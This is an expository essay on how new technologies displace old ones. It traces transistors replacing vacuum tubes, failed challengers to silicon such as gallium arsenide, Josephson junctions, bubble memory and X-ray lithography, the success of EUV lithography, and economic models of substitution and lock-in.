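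Manufacturing was still unreliable. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular Old Transistors Needs Art* (2016) says that in some cases four out of five early transistors were unusable. In 1959 Jean Hoerni at Fairchild Semiconductor developed the *planar process*, which leaves a protective layer of oxide on the silicon. Manufacturers use light to print patterns across a whole wafer, so they make many transistors at once. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild in 1959, worked out ways to put several components on one piece of semiconductor, called an *integrated circuit*. This reduced the number of soldered joints, which in a large enough machine built from separate transistors become as much of a problem as tube filaments had been.

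In 1959 transistors still cost about three times as much as tubes on average. They were also noisier at very high frequencies and worse at high voltages.

### The first customers

The transistor's first large civilian use was in hearing aids. Transistor models went on sale at the end of 1952, and by Dukat's account transistors replaced tubes in these devices in 1953, despite costing more than $8 each. Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket* explains that the savings on batteries, which were very expensive in a tube model, justified the price. A hearing aid also avoided most of the transistor's weaknesses, since it works at audio frequencies, uses little power and stays close to body temperature.

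Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments wanted a mass market for transistors and chose the pocket radio. He used germanium because he did not want to wait for silicon to be ready. The Regency TR-1, which Texas Instruments developed with IDEA, went on sale in late 1954 for $49.95. It had four transistors and sold about 150,000 units, according to Hackaday. Those radios used 600,000 transistors, equal to almost half of the 1.3 million the American industry sold in 1954. Some hearing-aid buyers had already paid extra for transistors, but a single radio model could use enough of them to make better production worthwhile.

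Military buyers cared about heat, weight and ruggedness, and they could pay more than consumers. O'Reilly's *Micro and Macro* says that military contracts encouraged manufacturers to make diffused silicon devices in considerable numbers. Niche markets like this one later became central to Clayton Christensen's theory of how newcomers displace established firms.

Manufacturers could also mix the two technologies. Car radios of the mid-1950s often used tubes everywhere except the output stage, where a power transistor saved space and battery current. Buyers had no reason to pay for transistors in the other stages. Early Atlantic steamers had similarly carried sails. Hybrids gave the new technology sales and practical experience before it could fully replace the old one.

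Transistors had none of these advantages in television. Size did not matter much in a living-room set, and Dukat noted that most of the power went to the circuits steering the picture tube's beam, which no transistor could yet drive. He expected transistors to appear in televisions once they cost the same as tubes. Battery-powered sets again gave transistors a way into the market. Television Digest (1960) reported that Sony was preparing to produce an 8-inch portable set with 19 germanium and 4 silicon transistors.

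### Sales and prices

The trade association for American electronics manufacturers recorded annual sales of vacuum tubes and transistors. The Radio Annual (1964) reprints its figures for *receiving tubes*, the small tubes in radios, televisions and similar equipment. The transistor figures come from Dukat for 1954 and 1955, Television Digest for 1959 to 1962, and the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971) for 1966 onward. Each average price is total sales value divided by units sold.

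| Year | Tubes sold (millions) | Average tube price | Transistors sold (millions) | Average transistor price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 385 | $0.72 | 1.3 | $3.89 |
| 1955 | 480 | $0.75 | 3.6 | $3.36 |
| 1959 | 433 | $0.85 | 82 | $2.70 |
| 1960 | 393 | $0.84 | 90 (9 months) | $2.46 |
| 1961 | 375 | $0.83 | 173 (11 months) | $1.59 |
| 1962 | 361 | $0.83 | 221 (11 months) | $1.21 |
| 1966 | 361 | $1.23 | 706 | $0.66 |
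| 1968 | 254 | $1.03 | 546 | $0.65 |
| 1970 | 185 | $0.90 | 312 | $1.02 |

Tube prices before and after 1962 are not comparable, because the Tariff Commission calculated value differently. Whichever series one uses, the average transistor became cheaper than the average tube sometime between 1962 and 1966.

Transistors overtook tubes in unit sales in the same period. If transistor sales grew at a steady rate from 1962 to 1966, they passed tube sales in 1964. But total sales overstate the demand for tubes in new equipment, because tubes wear out, and 37% of those sold in 1962 were domestic replacements. Manufacturers sold 188 million tubes for new equipment in 1961, and transistor sales that year were on course for about the same number. In 1962 transistors were clearly ahead of tubes for new equipment. Designers had thus switched two or three years before total sales showed it, just as orders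 for new steamships had changed before the fleet did. Neither comparison is exact, since a circuit may need more transistors than tubes, and some tubes held two or more amplifying units in one envelope.

Tube sales peaked at 480 million in 1955, and their value peaked at $384 million in 1957. Transistors cannot have caused the downturn, because the industry sold fewer than 4 million of them in 1955. Sales of tubes for new equipment had been highest in 1950, the first year of the series, and growing demand for replacements carried the total to its later peak. Tube sales held steady as transistors overtook them, and were almost the same in 1966 as in 1962, while transistor sales roughly tripled. Tube sales fell steeply only afterwards, halving in four years.

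Integrated circuits came too late to explain why transistors overtook tubes. According to Electronics World's *15 Billion Dollar Electronics Market* (1963), American sales of integrated circuits in 1962 were below $5 million, less than 2% of what the industry earned from transistors. Integrated circuits may explain some of the later fall in American transistor shipments, but imports explain more. By 1970 the United States was importing 602 million transistors a year at about 10 cents each. More expensive types made up a larger share of the transistors American factories still shipped, which probably explains the higher average price that year. Including imports and excluding exports, Americans used 665 million transistors and 219 million tubes in 1970.

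The price gap has a lot to do with how factories made the two devices. The Tariff Commission describes workers welding fine wires inside tubes and says some operations could not be automated. Tube makers had decades of practice at this work by 1954, and the average price of a tube did not fall between then and 1962. Transistor makers were still learning, and the average price of a transistor fell by more than two thirds over the same years.

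### The IBM 709 and 7090

IBM built almost the same computer with each technology. It announced the 709, a large scientific computer that used vacuum tubes, in 1957, and the 7090, its transistor version, in 1958. The engineering group that had designed the 709 moved on to the 7090. IBM said the 7090's internal speed was at least five times the 709's. According to the Computer History Museum, the 709 was short-lived because the 7090 replaced it a year later.

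Transistors were only part of the reason for that speed. The 709 performed about 42,000 additions a second, or one every 24 microseconds. Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090* gives 4.4 microseconds for an addition on the 7090, exactly two of its memory cycles. The 7090 had much faster magnetic memory, which IBM had developed for another computer. Faster logic alone would have sped up the 709 only slightly, because its memory was slow.

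Sources disagree about how the 7090's price compared with the 709's. A common claim is that the 7090 rented for half as much, while Computer History Wiki says it cost a third more. If the 7090 was five times as fast, as IBM said, it would have provided ten times as much computing per dollar at the lower price and nearly four times as much at the higher one. Customers also saved on electricity. A 709 installation used 100 to 250 kilowatts, and cooling it took almost as much again.

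IBM's transistorized 7090 was compatible with its vacuum-tube 709, so customers could keep their existing programs. Software, one of the most expensive things a computer needed, therefore gave them little reason to stay with tubes. A new machine that required new programs would have met much more resistance, even at the same speed and price.

### The nuvistor and the uses tubes kept

Tube makers responded with smaller and more efficient tubes. General Electric introduced a miniature tube in 1958. Transistors could not yet work at high temperatures, frequencies or voltages, according to Radio-Electronics' *Tiny Tube Steals Transistor's Thunder* (1958). In 1959 RCA announced the *nuvistor*, a thimble-sized tube with nested cylindrical electrodes, made of metal and ceramic instead of the usual glass. RCA (1959) promised that it would be smaller, use less power and be more reliable.

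RCA's nuvistor, a tiny vacuum tube, is a better example of the sailing-ship effect than most of the improvements in sail. Electronics World's *Tiny Vacuum Tube Rivals Transistor* (1959) presented it as a way to help tubes compete with transistors, and Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular Nuvistor Vacuums Last Gasp* (2021) says RCA chose the name to evoke transistors. But designers had been shrinking tubes for high-frequency work before tubes had a rival, so RCA might have made something similar anyway.

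RCA chose a good target for the nuvistor, because high-frequency transistors were still noisy and had little gain in 1959, and the nuvistor worked well at those frequencies. But it still had a heated cathode, so it could not remove the limit on machines with very large numbers of tubes. It kept tubes in use where one or two good amplifiers mattered more than thousands of cheap switches.

Color television kept tubes in volume production the longest. Electronics' *Anxiety Amid Affluence* (1965) reports that many set makers were still hesitating over transistors in December 1965. Switching required new engineering and production methods, and the high-voltage and high-frequency circuits still needed tubes. By 1974, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Mounts* (1974), most receiving tubes were sold for use in new and old television sets, and others for high-voltage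 or high-current circuits. Tubes also survived in powerful radio transmitters and in guitar amplifiers, where musicians like the way tubes distort sound.

### The technology and the firms

At least at first, outsiders did not displace the established firms as transistors replaced tubes. AT&T, itself a well-established company, licensed the transistor to others instead of keeping it to itself. O'Reilly counts 4 American companies selling transistors in 1951 and 26 by 1956. They included large tube makers such as RCA, General Electric and Raytheon. In the mid-1950s Raytheon was the largest company selling transistors on the open market.

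The lead then passed to newer entrants. Texas Instruments, which had grown out of a company that searched for oil, dominated silicon transistors for several years and took business from Raytheon. Fairchild, which developed the planar process, was founded only in 1957. Raytheon had adopted transistors early, but Dukat, a manager there, doubted silicon and misjudged which type would win. Investors do not seem to have foreseen this split between the companies. Time's *Transistor Transition* reported that in a single year of the late 1950s, shares in Texas Instruments, Raytheon and Fairchild's parent company all roughly tripled.

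Tube makers were aware of the threat, though they sometimes misjudged its timing. A General Electric manager forecast that tube sales in 1960 would hold at the previous year's level, but they fell by 9%. In 1965 the company announced that it would move tube production from Tell City, Indiana, to a plant in Kentucky. A member of the U.S. Tariff Commission wrote in September 1974 that General Electric's management had foreseen the general decline. Neither plant made semiconductors. Winding grids and welding wires did not prepare workers to grow crystals, so a company could move into transistors while its tube workers lost their jobs.

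RCA closed its tube plant in Cincinnati, which had also briefly made a few types of transistor. The company had sales of $3.3 billion in 1970. By 1974 three producers controlled what was left of American tube manufacturing. For a company with many other products, the end of tubes meant losing one business rather than the whole firm.

In Japan, established firms kept the lead. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan became the world's largest producer of transistors* dates the country's lead in germanium transistors to 1959 and names Toshiba, Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu among the companies that built or expanded factories as production shifted to silicon. The first three had made tubes. Transistors replaced tubes in both Japan and the United States, but newcomers took the lead from the tube makers only in the United States.

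## Newcomers that failed to displace silicon, 1960s to 2020s

Steamships and transistors are famous because they displaced older technologies, but most newcomers that were supposed to outdo an incumbent and failed are forgotten. Because of this *selection bias*, a list of famous displacements cannot show how often late entrants succeed. The list would be the same whether 20 of 25 attempts had succeeded or 20 of 2,000.

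Computer memory gives some idea of how much is missing. The Computer History Museum's *1977* lists eleven kinds of memory that the industry soon forgot, with examples of hardware from 1962 to 1979. Even this list leaves out ideas that failed before anyone built something a museum could display.

Silicon was a newcomer in 1954. Once established, it faced well-funded challengers that promised to eventually outperform it, including gallium arsenide logic, superconducting switches and magnetic bubble memory. X-ray lithography challenged the optical equipment that prints patterns on silicon chips. All four failed to displace the established technology. These cases show how an entrant with a real technical advantage can lose, but not how often such challengers succeed, because they were chosen for having failed.

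### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Microwaves & RF's *Transistors Pick Up Speed With GaAs* puts gallium arsenide's electron mobility (the speed electrons reach in a given electric field) at six times silicon's. The speedup for a whole computer is smaller, because signals also have to charge the wires between transistors and wait for memory. With features of the same size, gallium arsenide logic was at best about three times as fast as silicon.

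Silicon was much easier to manufacture with than gallium arsenide. It readily grows an excellent insulating layer of oxide, which the most common type of silicon transistor uses to separate its control electrode from the crystal. Nobody had a practical equivalent for gallium arsenide, whose wafers were also smaller, more expensive and more brittle. Air Force Magazine (1989) reported that gallium arsenide and similar compounds should in theory replace silicon in high-performance computing, but were hard to work with, and their processing had not kept pace.

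Seymour Cray, who had designed the world's fastest computers for decades, began work on a gallium arsenide machine, the Cray-3, in the early 1980s. It was to be ten times as fast as the Cray-2, according to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*. The board of his company, Cray Research, considered the project too risky and in 1989 spun it off as Cray Computer Corporation with a $100 million investment. The new company spent more than $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* (1995).

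Cray Computer had to develop much of its own manufacturing. It acquired a gallium arsenide foundry, struggled to get acceptable yields, and needed special robots to assemble the tightly packed circuits (Smith, 1995, *CASH-STARVED CRAY COMPUTER CLOSES, SEEKS CHAPTER 11*). The computer designer Gordon Bell told the Los Angeles Times that off the beaten path "you have to make all the inventions yourself and fund them yourself."

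Cray Computer missed a test deadline in December 1991, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory canceled its $30 million order. The laboratory chose a C-90 from Cray Research instead, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray* reported. A Cray-3 reached the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) on loan in May 1993. NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* says its 480-megahertz clock was the fastest of any supercomputer then available. But the C-90, which used silicon, came to market at about the same time with similar performance, according to Smith. Cray Computer filed for bankruptcy in March 1995 without completing a sale.

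The Cray-3 might have failed even if it had been built from silicon, so its failure is not clear evidence against gallium arsenide. Cray's design used a few custom processors costing around two million dollars each, while rivals were combining processors that cost tens of thousands. Military spending on supercomputers was also falling.

Gallium arsenide did much better in radio. A phone's radio amplifier has to work well at high frequencies but needs few transistors, so the difficulty of making large gallium arsenide circuits matters little. Schindler recalls engineers joking well into the 1990s that gallium arsenide was the technology of the future and always would be. Manufacturers now make billions of gallium arsenide chips a year, many of them for phones. The nuvistor had kept vacuum tubes in use for a similar reason, but tubes were an old technology that was being replaced.

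### IBM's Josephson computer

A *Josephson junction* is an extremely thin insulator between two superconductors, metals that carry current without resistance when very cold. Pairs of electrons can tunnel through the insulator with no voltage across it. If the current exceeds a critical value, or a magnetic field lowers that value below the current, a few thousandths of a volt suddenly appear across the insulator. The junction can therefore act as a very fast, low-power switch, as long as liquid helium keeps it at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

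IBM began work on Josephson junctions in 1964 with one researcher. In 1965 it gave up on an earlier, slower superconducting switch, the cryotron, because it could not make the circuits reliably. By the early 1980s the Josephson project employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year, according to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016). The National Security Agency, which hoped to use a Josephson computer to break Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of the cost.

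The switches themselves were very fast, with delays as short as 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per gate, according to *Superconductivity at IBM*, a history by IBM researchers (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). IBM's most complex test system had about ten levels of logic on its critical path, which would take 0.13 nanoseconds at that speed, but its shortest cycle was 3.7 nanoseconds. Signals also had to travel between chips, and the gates needed time to reset. The system had no working fast memory either, so the engineers substituted a wire that delayed the signal by one nanosecond.

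The need to reset IBM's gates limited the whole design. Once switched on, the gates stayed on, so the computer had to turn them off at the end of every cycle by running them on alternating current, which passes through zero each time it reverses. If the current reversed too quickly, a gate sometimes went straight to the opposite "on" state, a failure called *punchthrough*. The researchers who discovered this in 1971 thought it would never happen below a certain rate of reversal. Later work showed that slowing the reversal reduced the probability exponentially but never to zero.

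Even a small chance of failure per reset matters in a large machine. A machine with 300,000 gates and a one-nanosecond cycle could perform 26 billion billion resets a day, so to fail only once a day it would need a failure probability of about 4 in 100 billion billion per reset. Gallagher and colleagues say it was hard to see how a practical cycle could ever be much shorter than a nanosecond, although a single gate could switch more than 70 times faster.

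In 1980 IBM asked a committee to predict how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson circuits could overtake it. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. It also found that silicon engineers had shrunk their circuits without the overheating many had feared. Twelve of the fifteen members of a later task force voted to cancel IBM's Josephson project. IBM gave it two more years under a new manager, Joseph Logue, who thought bad management might be to blame.

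Critics had said that nobody could make such thin insulating barriers precisely enough for a computer, but over those two years a development line proved them wrong, meeting most of its targets by mid-1983. IBM never produced a robust design for the memory chip it wanted, which would store about 4,000 bits and deliver one in a nanosecond. A second comparison found that the computer's advantage over silicon would probably be only about threefold when it reached the market and would shrink after that. IBM canceled the project on September 23, 1983.

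Mody found that veterans of the project still disagree about which problem was decisive. Japan's experience makes mismanagement at IBM a less convincing explanation. The Japanese government funded Josephson computing from 1981 to 1989, under different managers, and that effort also ended with the conclusion that silicon had advanced too fast. Fujitsu demonstrated a 4,000-bit Josephson memory in 1988, but by then IBM had a slightly larger silicon memory that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature.

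The silicon in IBM's comparison was the bipolar type, a descendant of the junction transistor. About a decade later, another kind of silicon transistor replaced it in fast computers, partly because its power use rose too much as it shrank. Bipolar silicon had a limit, as the vacuum tube did, but the Josephson junction did not replace it. The junctions survived in SQUIDs, extremely sensitive magnetic detectors used in astronomy, submarine detection and epilepsy research. A detector may need only one or two junctions, and its users accept liquid helium to get the sensitivity.

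### Bubble memory

Bubble memory stored data as tiny magnetized regions, called bubbles, in a thin film. A rotating magnetic field moved the bubbles along fixed tracks to a sensor, which read a bubble as a 1 and its absence as a 0. The memory kept its data when the power was off and, unlike a disk drive, had no moving parts. Some engineers hoped it would replace both disks and memory chips.

Nearly every major electronics firm was interested in bubble memory by the mid-1970s, and the industry spent an estimated $1 billion researching it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I*. Texas Instruments spent more than $50 million before giving up in 1981. Time's *Products fizzle and profits plummet at Texas Instruments* reported that too few computer makers had adopted bubble memory. Intel continued with it until 1986, according to the collectors' website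 ChipsEtc's *Texas Instruments bubble memory module (1977)*.

Bubble memory competed with semiconductor memory, which was faster, and with disks, which stored large amounts of data more cheaply. Semiconductor memory could go directly to any bit, while a bubble memory had to wait for the bit to come around. Both competitors kept improving, and the market left between them shrank. According to ChipsEtc, the price per bit of bubble memory never fell below that of floppy disk drives. It sold where vibration or dirt would have ruined a disk, as in machine-tool controllers, fighter aircraft and satellites.

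### The moving target

A new device must compete with the incumbent as it will be when the device goes on sale, but engineers often compare a device still in the laboratory with the incumbent's current version.

Suppose an entrant is ten times better today and needs eight years to reach the market. An incumbent that doubles its performance every two years will double four times in those eight years, making it 16 times better. The entrant then arrives with 10/16, or about 0.6, of the incumbent's performance. If A is the initial advantage, T the delay and D the incumbent's doubling time, then

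advantage on arrival = A × 2^(−T/D)

The entrant loses its whole advantage after D × log₂(A) years.

| Advantage today | Lasts, if the incumbent doubles every 2 years | Lasts, if it doubles every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 100 times | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |

Pease, writing about lithography, concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. The table shows why a large margin helps, but also that the margin needed depends on how long the entrant takes to reach the market. A tenfold advantage is ample for an entrant two years from market but too little for one that needs eight. IBM's transistorized 7090 was about five times as fast as the 709 it replaced, and it was available almost immediately.

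The arithmetic holds the entrant's design fixed during development. If the entrant instead doubles every four years, it improves fourfold in eight years and arrives 2.5 times better than the incumbent. But improvement costs money, and silicon's sales paid for its progress. Gallagher and colleagues listed this self-funded progress first among the reasons for IBM's decision. The Josephson project had no sales, so it depended on IBM and the government to fund every further improvement.

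Doubling every two years also describes the number of transistors on a chip better than it describes the speed of a whole computer. IBM's estimates also fell because its engineers were discovering faults in their own technology. The formula therefore overstates how quickly silicon closed some of these gaps, though Cray aimed for a tenfold gain, spent about a decade on it, and ended up roughly level with silicon.

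### X-rays against optical lithography

Chipmakers use *lithography* to print circuit patterns. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive material called a resist and shine light onto it through a patterned mask. A chemical then dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed resist, leaving the pattern behind. Smaller patterns make faster chips, so the main measure of a lithography machine is the smallest feature it can print.

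X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths than light, so they can print finer features. According to Pease, researchers used an electron beam in 1960 to make lines less than 0.1 micrometers (a ten-thousandth of a millimeter) wide, far finer than optical machines could print then. Around 1980, experts expected one of these methods to replace optical lithography within the decade.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, investigated why this did not happen. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986. The experts had based their prediction on a standard formula:

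smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on the resist and on how well the factory controls the process. Around 1980 the experts took k to be 1, NA to be at most 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 0.24 micrometers, which gave a limit of 1.44 micrometers.

The figure for NA seemed well founded. A larger lens prints finer features but has a smaller *depth of focus*, the distance the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², and manufacturers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature, or 3 × wavelength / NA. The wavelength cancels, so NA could be at most 0.5/3, or about 0.167. The machines then in use focused light with mirrors, whose NA was very hard to raise above the same figure.

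All of these constraints loosened in the 1980s. New machines used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and Nikon and Canon learned to make much larger ones. Chipmakers got better at keeping wafers flat and in position, and could accept a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, which raises the permitted NA to 0.5. Better resists and process control brought k down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the wavelength unchanged, the formula gives:

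| Assumptions | NA | k | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 micrometers |
| Larger lenses | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 micrometers |
| Larger lenses and the best laboratory process | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 micrometers |

By 1994 experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 micrometers, one seventh of the earlier figure, and expected chipmakers to replace it for their most advanced work within three or four years. That prediction failed too. Resor describes a later industry plan under which optical lithography would last another six years and a successor would print 0.1-micrometer features, but optical machines ended up printing those as well.

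The formula was correct, but the experts had treated the current values of k and NA as if physics fixed them. Henderson concludes that a technology's limits depend on its components, its complements and the skill of its users, all of which can improve. Her study has its own selection bias, because a technology that lasts unexpectedly long attracts more curiosity than one that reaches its limits on schedule. It is still strong evidence that experts can be wrong by a factor of seven when they calculate a technology's limit from real physics.

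The features that X-ray lithography had to print kept shrinking while it was being developed. Its first machines were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometers. By 1994 they had to print features of about 0.1 micrometers, which meant fitting at least 100 times as many into the same area. Optical machines projected a reduced image of a mask five times the size of the final pattern. X-ray masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the pattern, so their features had to be as fine as those on the chip. Powerful X-ray sources were also extremely expensive. According to SemiWiki, the need for a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, was one cause of the failure. IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography.

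An electron beam fine enough to draw sharp features takes a long time to cover a wafer. Mask makers could accept this because one mask prints many wafers, and they adopted electron beams to make the increasingly precise masks that optical lithography needed. Electron beams thus supported optical lithography after losing the main market to it, much as sailing ships carried coal for steamers.

### Extreme ultraviolet, the newcomer that got through

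Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (0.0135 micrometers), close to that of X-rays. It was one of the possible successors in the plan Resor describes. It entered volume production around 2019, after decades of delay.

By then optical lithography really had slowed down. Its wavelength had stopped at 193 nanometers, and putting water between the lens and the wafer had raised NA to 1.35. For a single exposure of closely spaced lines, k cannot go below 0.25, so the smallest feature was about 36 nanometers. Chipmakers printed smaller features by splitting one layer's pattern among several exposures, but each extra exposure added cost and another chance of misalignment. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 could print 16-nanometer features in one exposure with a k of 0.4, which was easy to achieve.

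EUV also avoided the problems that had defeated X-ray lithography. It projects a reduced image using mirrors, so its masks can be four times the size of the pattern. Its light comes from droplets of tin heated by a laser, so it needs no synchrotron. Engineers eventually made this source bright enough to expose more than a hundred wafers an hour. ASML, already the leading maker of optical machines, developed the system, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for it, whereas Cray had no such group of future customers sharing his costs.

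The other entrants had failed after long delays because silicon and its optical tools kept improving in the meantime. EUV could succeed despite its long delay because the finest pattern that optical machines could print in a single exposure had hardly changed for more than ten years. Chipmakers bought EUV machines for the most detailed layers, where one EUV exposure replaced several optical ones, and kept using optical machines for the rest.

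## The search for a general rule of displacement, 1971 to the 2020s

Engineers had sound technical reasons for betting on gallium arsenide, X-ray lithography and transistors. Since the early 1970s, economists and management researchers have looked for a rule to predict which such bets would succeed. Most of the early rules were based on a few well-known cases, and they held up less well when later researchers tested them on larger collections of technologies.

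### Market share on a straight line

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula for how a new technology takes sales from an old one. If s is the new technology's share of the market and k is a constant, the share grows at the rate

ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

Growth is slow at first because s is small. It is fastest when the two technologies split the market evenly, then slows because the old technology has few sales left to lose. The solution is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. With m as the date of the even split, it rearranges to

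ln(s / (1 − s)) = k × (t − m)

Plotted against time, the left-hand side is a straight line, so two early readings of market share are enough to forecast the whole takeover.

American unit sales of transistors and vacuum tubes make a good test. The forecasts below come from a line through the 1954 and 1959 figures.

| Year | Transistors' share of sales | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 0.34% | used to fit the line |
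| 1955 | 0.74% | 0.75% |
| 1959 | 16% | used to fit the line |
| 1962 | 40% | 68% |
| 1966 | 66% | 98% |
| 1970 | 63% | 99.9% |

The line fits almost perfectly up to 1959. A forecaster that year would have expected transistors to catch up with tubes in 1961, but they took until 1964. In 1970 tubes still made up more than a third of the devices American manufacturers sold and, after accounting for imports and exports, a quarter of those Americans used. Tubes had kept selling as replacements and for use in color televisions.

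Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, set out the formula's assumptions, including that new technologies often replace old ones completely and that k stays the same once a substitution has begun. The second assumption was not true of transistors. The first is the more serious problem, because it makes the formula always predict complete replacement. No value of k describes a technology that wins 10% of a market and stops there. Fisher and Pry reported that their formula fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well, but they tested it only on substitutions, which leaves out the new technologies that never displaced anything.

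The formula also has no term for price or performance, so it can describe a takeover that is under way but can't explain it or predict which technology will reach a given level of performance first. Dattee and colleagues built a simulation in which buyers weigh each technology's performance against its price. In the simulation, sales of the old technology drop suddenly when the new one takes off, a pattern they also find in sales of memory chips and video formats. American tube sales followed a similar pattern after 1966.

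Cooper and Schendel (1976) studied established firms in seven industries, including vacuum tubes and steam locomotives, and found that sales of the old technology often kept growing after the new one reached the market. Healthy sales are therefore poor evidence that an incumbent is safe. Tube sales, for example, peaked four years after the first transistor production line opened.

### Foster's curves and the disk-drive makers

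In his 1986 book, Richard Foster, a management consultant at McKinsey, used the S-curve to explain why leading companies lose. He argued that leaders keep spending on a technology whose curve is flattening, while attackers get more improvement per dollar from a newer one. In *Choosing Technology* (2020), Gans, Kearney and colleagues explain the shape of Foster's curve by what engineers do at each stage. At first they explore, which teaches them a lot but hardly improves the product. Then they exploit what they have learned until they run out of improvements to make.

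Foster's advice is useful only if a company can recognize that its curve is flattening. Clayton Christensen examined this in a 1992 study of disk-drive components. Drive makers had long used recording heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and expected to replace them with thin-film heads, which could pack data more densely. Firms decided at different times that ferrite had reached its limit, and some that kept using it later achieved much higher densities than others had when they gave it up.

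So a firm's curve can flatten because its engineers have stopped working on the old technology. Someone looking only at that firm's products would think the technology had reached its limit, even if a competitor saw several more years of progress in it. Christensen also found that attackers had no consistent advantage in components. Established firms led the change to new components, and switching early did not reliably benefit firms.

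Gans and colleagues go further, arguing that if the curve's shape depends on how much a firm explores before it exploits, the firm helps to create its own curve. They compare two electric-car companies that chose lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place built its business around existing batteries, with stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and collapsed in 2013 after investors had put in more than $1 billion. Tesla started with an expensive sports car, whose buyers cared less about price, and kept developing the battery while lithium-ion costs fell, by 90% between 2010 and 2018.

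This comparison is better evidence about the companies than about the technology. Better Place failed, but the lithium-ion battery did not, and other carmakers could also benefit from cheaper cells. Gans and colleagues suggest that strategy, not physics, limits long-term performance, but that seems too strong as a general claim. RCA and General Electric tried several ways of improving the vacuum tube, and all of them kept the hot cathode.

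### Entry from below

Christensen's better-known theory, published in 1997, depends less on ceilings. In it, a newcomer starts out worse than the incumbent on the measure most buyers care about but better on another. A small group of buyers values that other quality, and their purchases pay for further improvement. Meanwhile, the incumbent improves beyond what most buyers can use. The newcomer can therefore take the main market once it is good enough for those buyers, even if it is still behind on the measure they care about.

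His main example was again the disk drive. Eight-inch drives stored too little for mainframes, which used 14-inch drives, but minicomputer makers wanted them because they were small. The leading drive makers concentrated on their mainframe customers. As the smaller drives improved, newer firms entered the mainframe market.

In this theory, a newcomer can take over a market before the performance curves cross. The crossing-level rule is about which technology first reaches a fixed goal, so a newcomer could take most of an incumbent's customers and still not be the first to reach a very demanding goal. A newcomer can also pull ahead in performance long before it takes the market. Early transatlantic steamers were faster than sailing ships decades before steamers took over the cotton trade.

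Transistors fit Christensen's theory in some respects. They sold in hearing aids while they were still useless in televisions. But he expected such newcomers to be cheaper as well as simpler, and in 1954 the average transistor cost more than five times as much as the average tube. Bubble memory is harder for the theory to explain, because it had the right kind of niche, in machine tools and aircraft, but never spread beyond it.

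*Demystifying Disruption* reviews other objections to the theory. One is that it is circular, because people use "disruptive" for both the technology and its effect. If a technology is called disruptive only after it has displaced incumbents, the claim that disruptive technologies displace incumbents is true by definition. Another is that the theory is unclear about what counts as disruption. A new technology may outperform the old one without outselling it, and it may do either without the leading firm losing its position.

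### When the better technology stays behind

Foster and Christensen expected that a technology with enough potential would eventually win. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which it might not. He assumed *increasing returns to adoption*, meaning that each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next. For instance, manufacturers get better at making it, and repair shops learn to fix it. Economists use the term *lock-in* when adoption has given a technology such an advantage that a better rival cannot displace it.

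The numbers in this table are invented to show how the model works.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Value of A to the next buyer | Value of B to the next buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 14 | 18 |
| 30 | 16 | 24 |

The first buyer gets 10 from A and 6 from B, so chooses A. That makes A slightly more valuable and leaves B at 6, so the next buyer has even more reason to choose A. After 30 purchases, A is worth 16 to the next buyer, but B would be worth 24 if all 30 had bought it instead. Although every buyer made the best choice available at the time, together they ended up with the worse technology.

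Arthur's main model adds chance. Suppose half of all buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, the other half value A at 5 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. B is better on average, at 9 against 7.5. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose their favorites. Once A is six adopters ahead, even buyers who started out favoring B get more from A, and once B is three ahead, those who favored A get more from B. After that, everyone buys the leading technology.

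Until then, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If the two technologies start level, A, the worse one, has a one in three chance of winning, which requires getting six adopters ahead before B gets three ahead. A head start of three adopters raises A's chance to two in three, and a head start of six guarantees that it wins.

A head start matters more in Arthur's model, where a technology improves only when people adopt it and a newcomer without adopters stays at the bottom of its curve. In the logistic example, the newcomer improves with time whether or not anyone buys it, so a long delay barely affects which technology reaches a high goal first.

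Robin Cowan (1990) applied the theory to nuclear reactors. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat from the core. Cowan attributes this to the US Navy, which chose the design for submarines and paid for its early development. When utilities began ordering reactors, the light-water design was far ahead in experience, and it was entrenched by the time gas-cooled and heavy-water alternatives were ready. He argued that engineers considered light water inferior to some of these alternatives.

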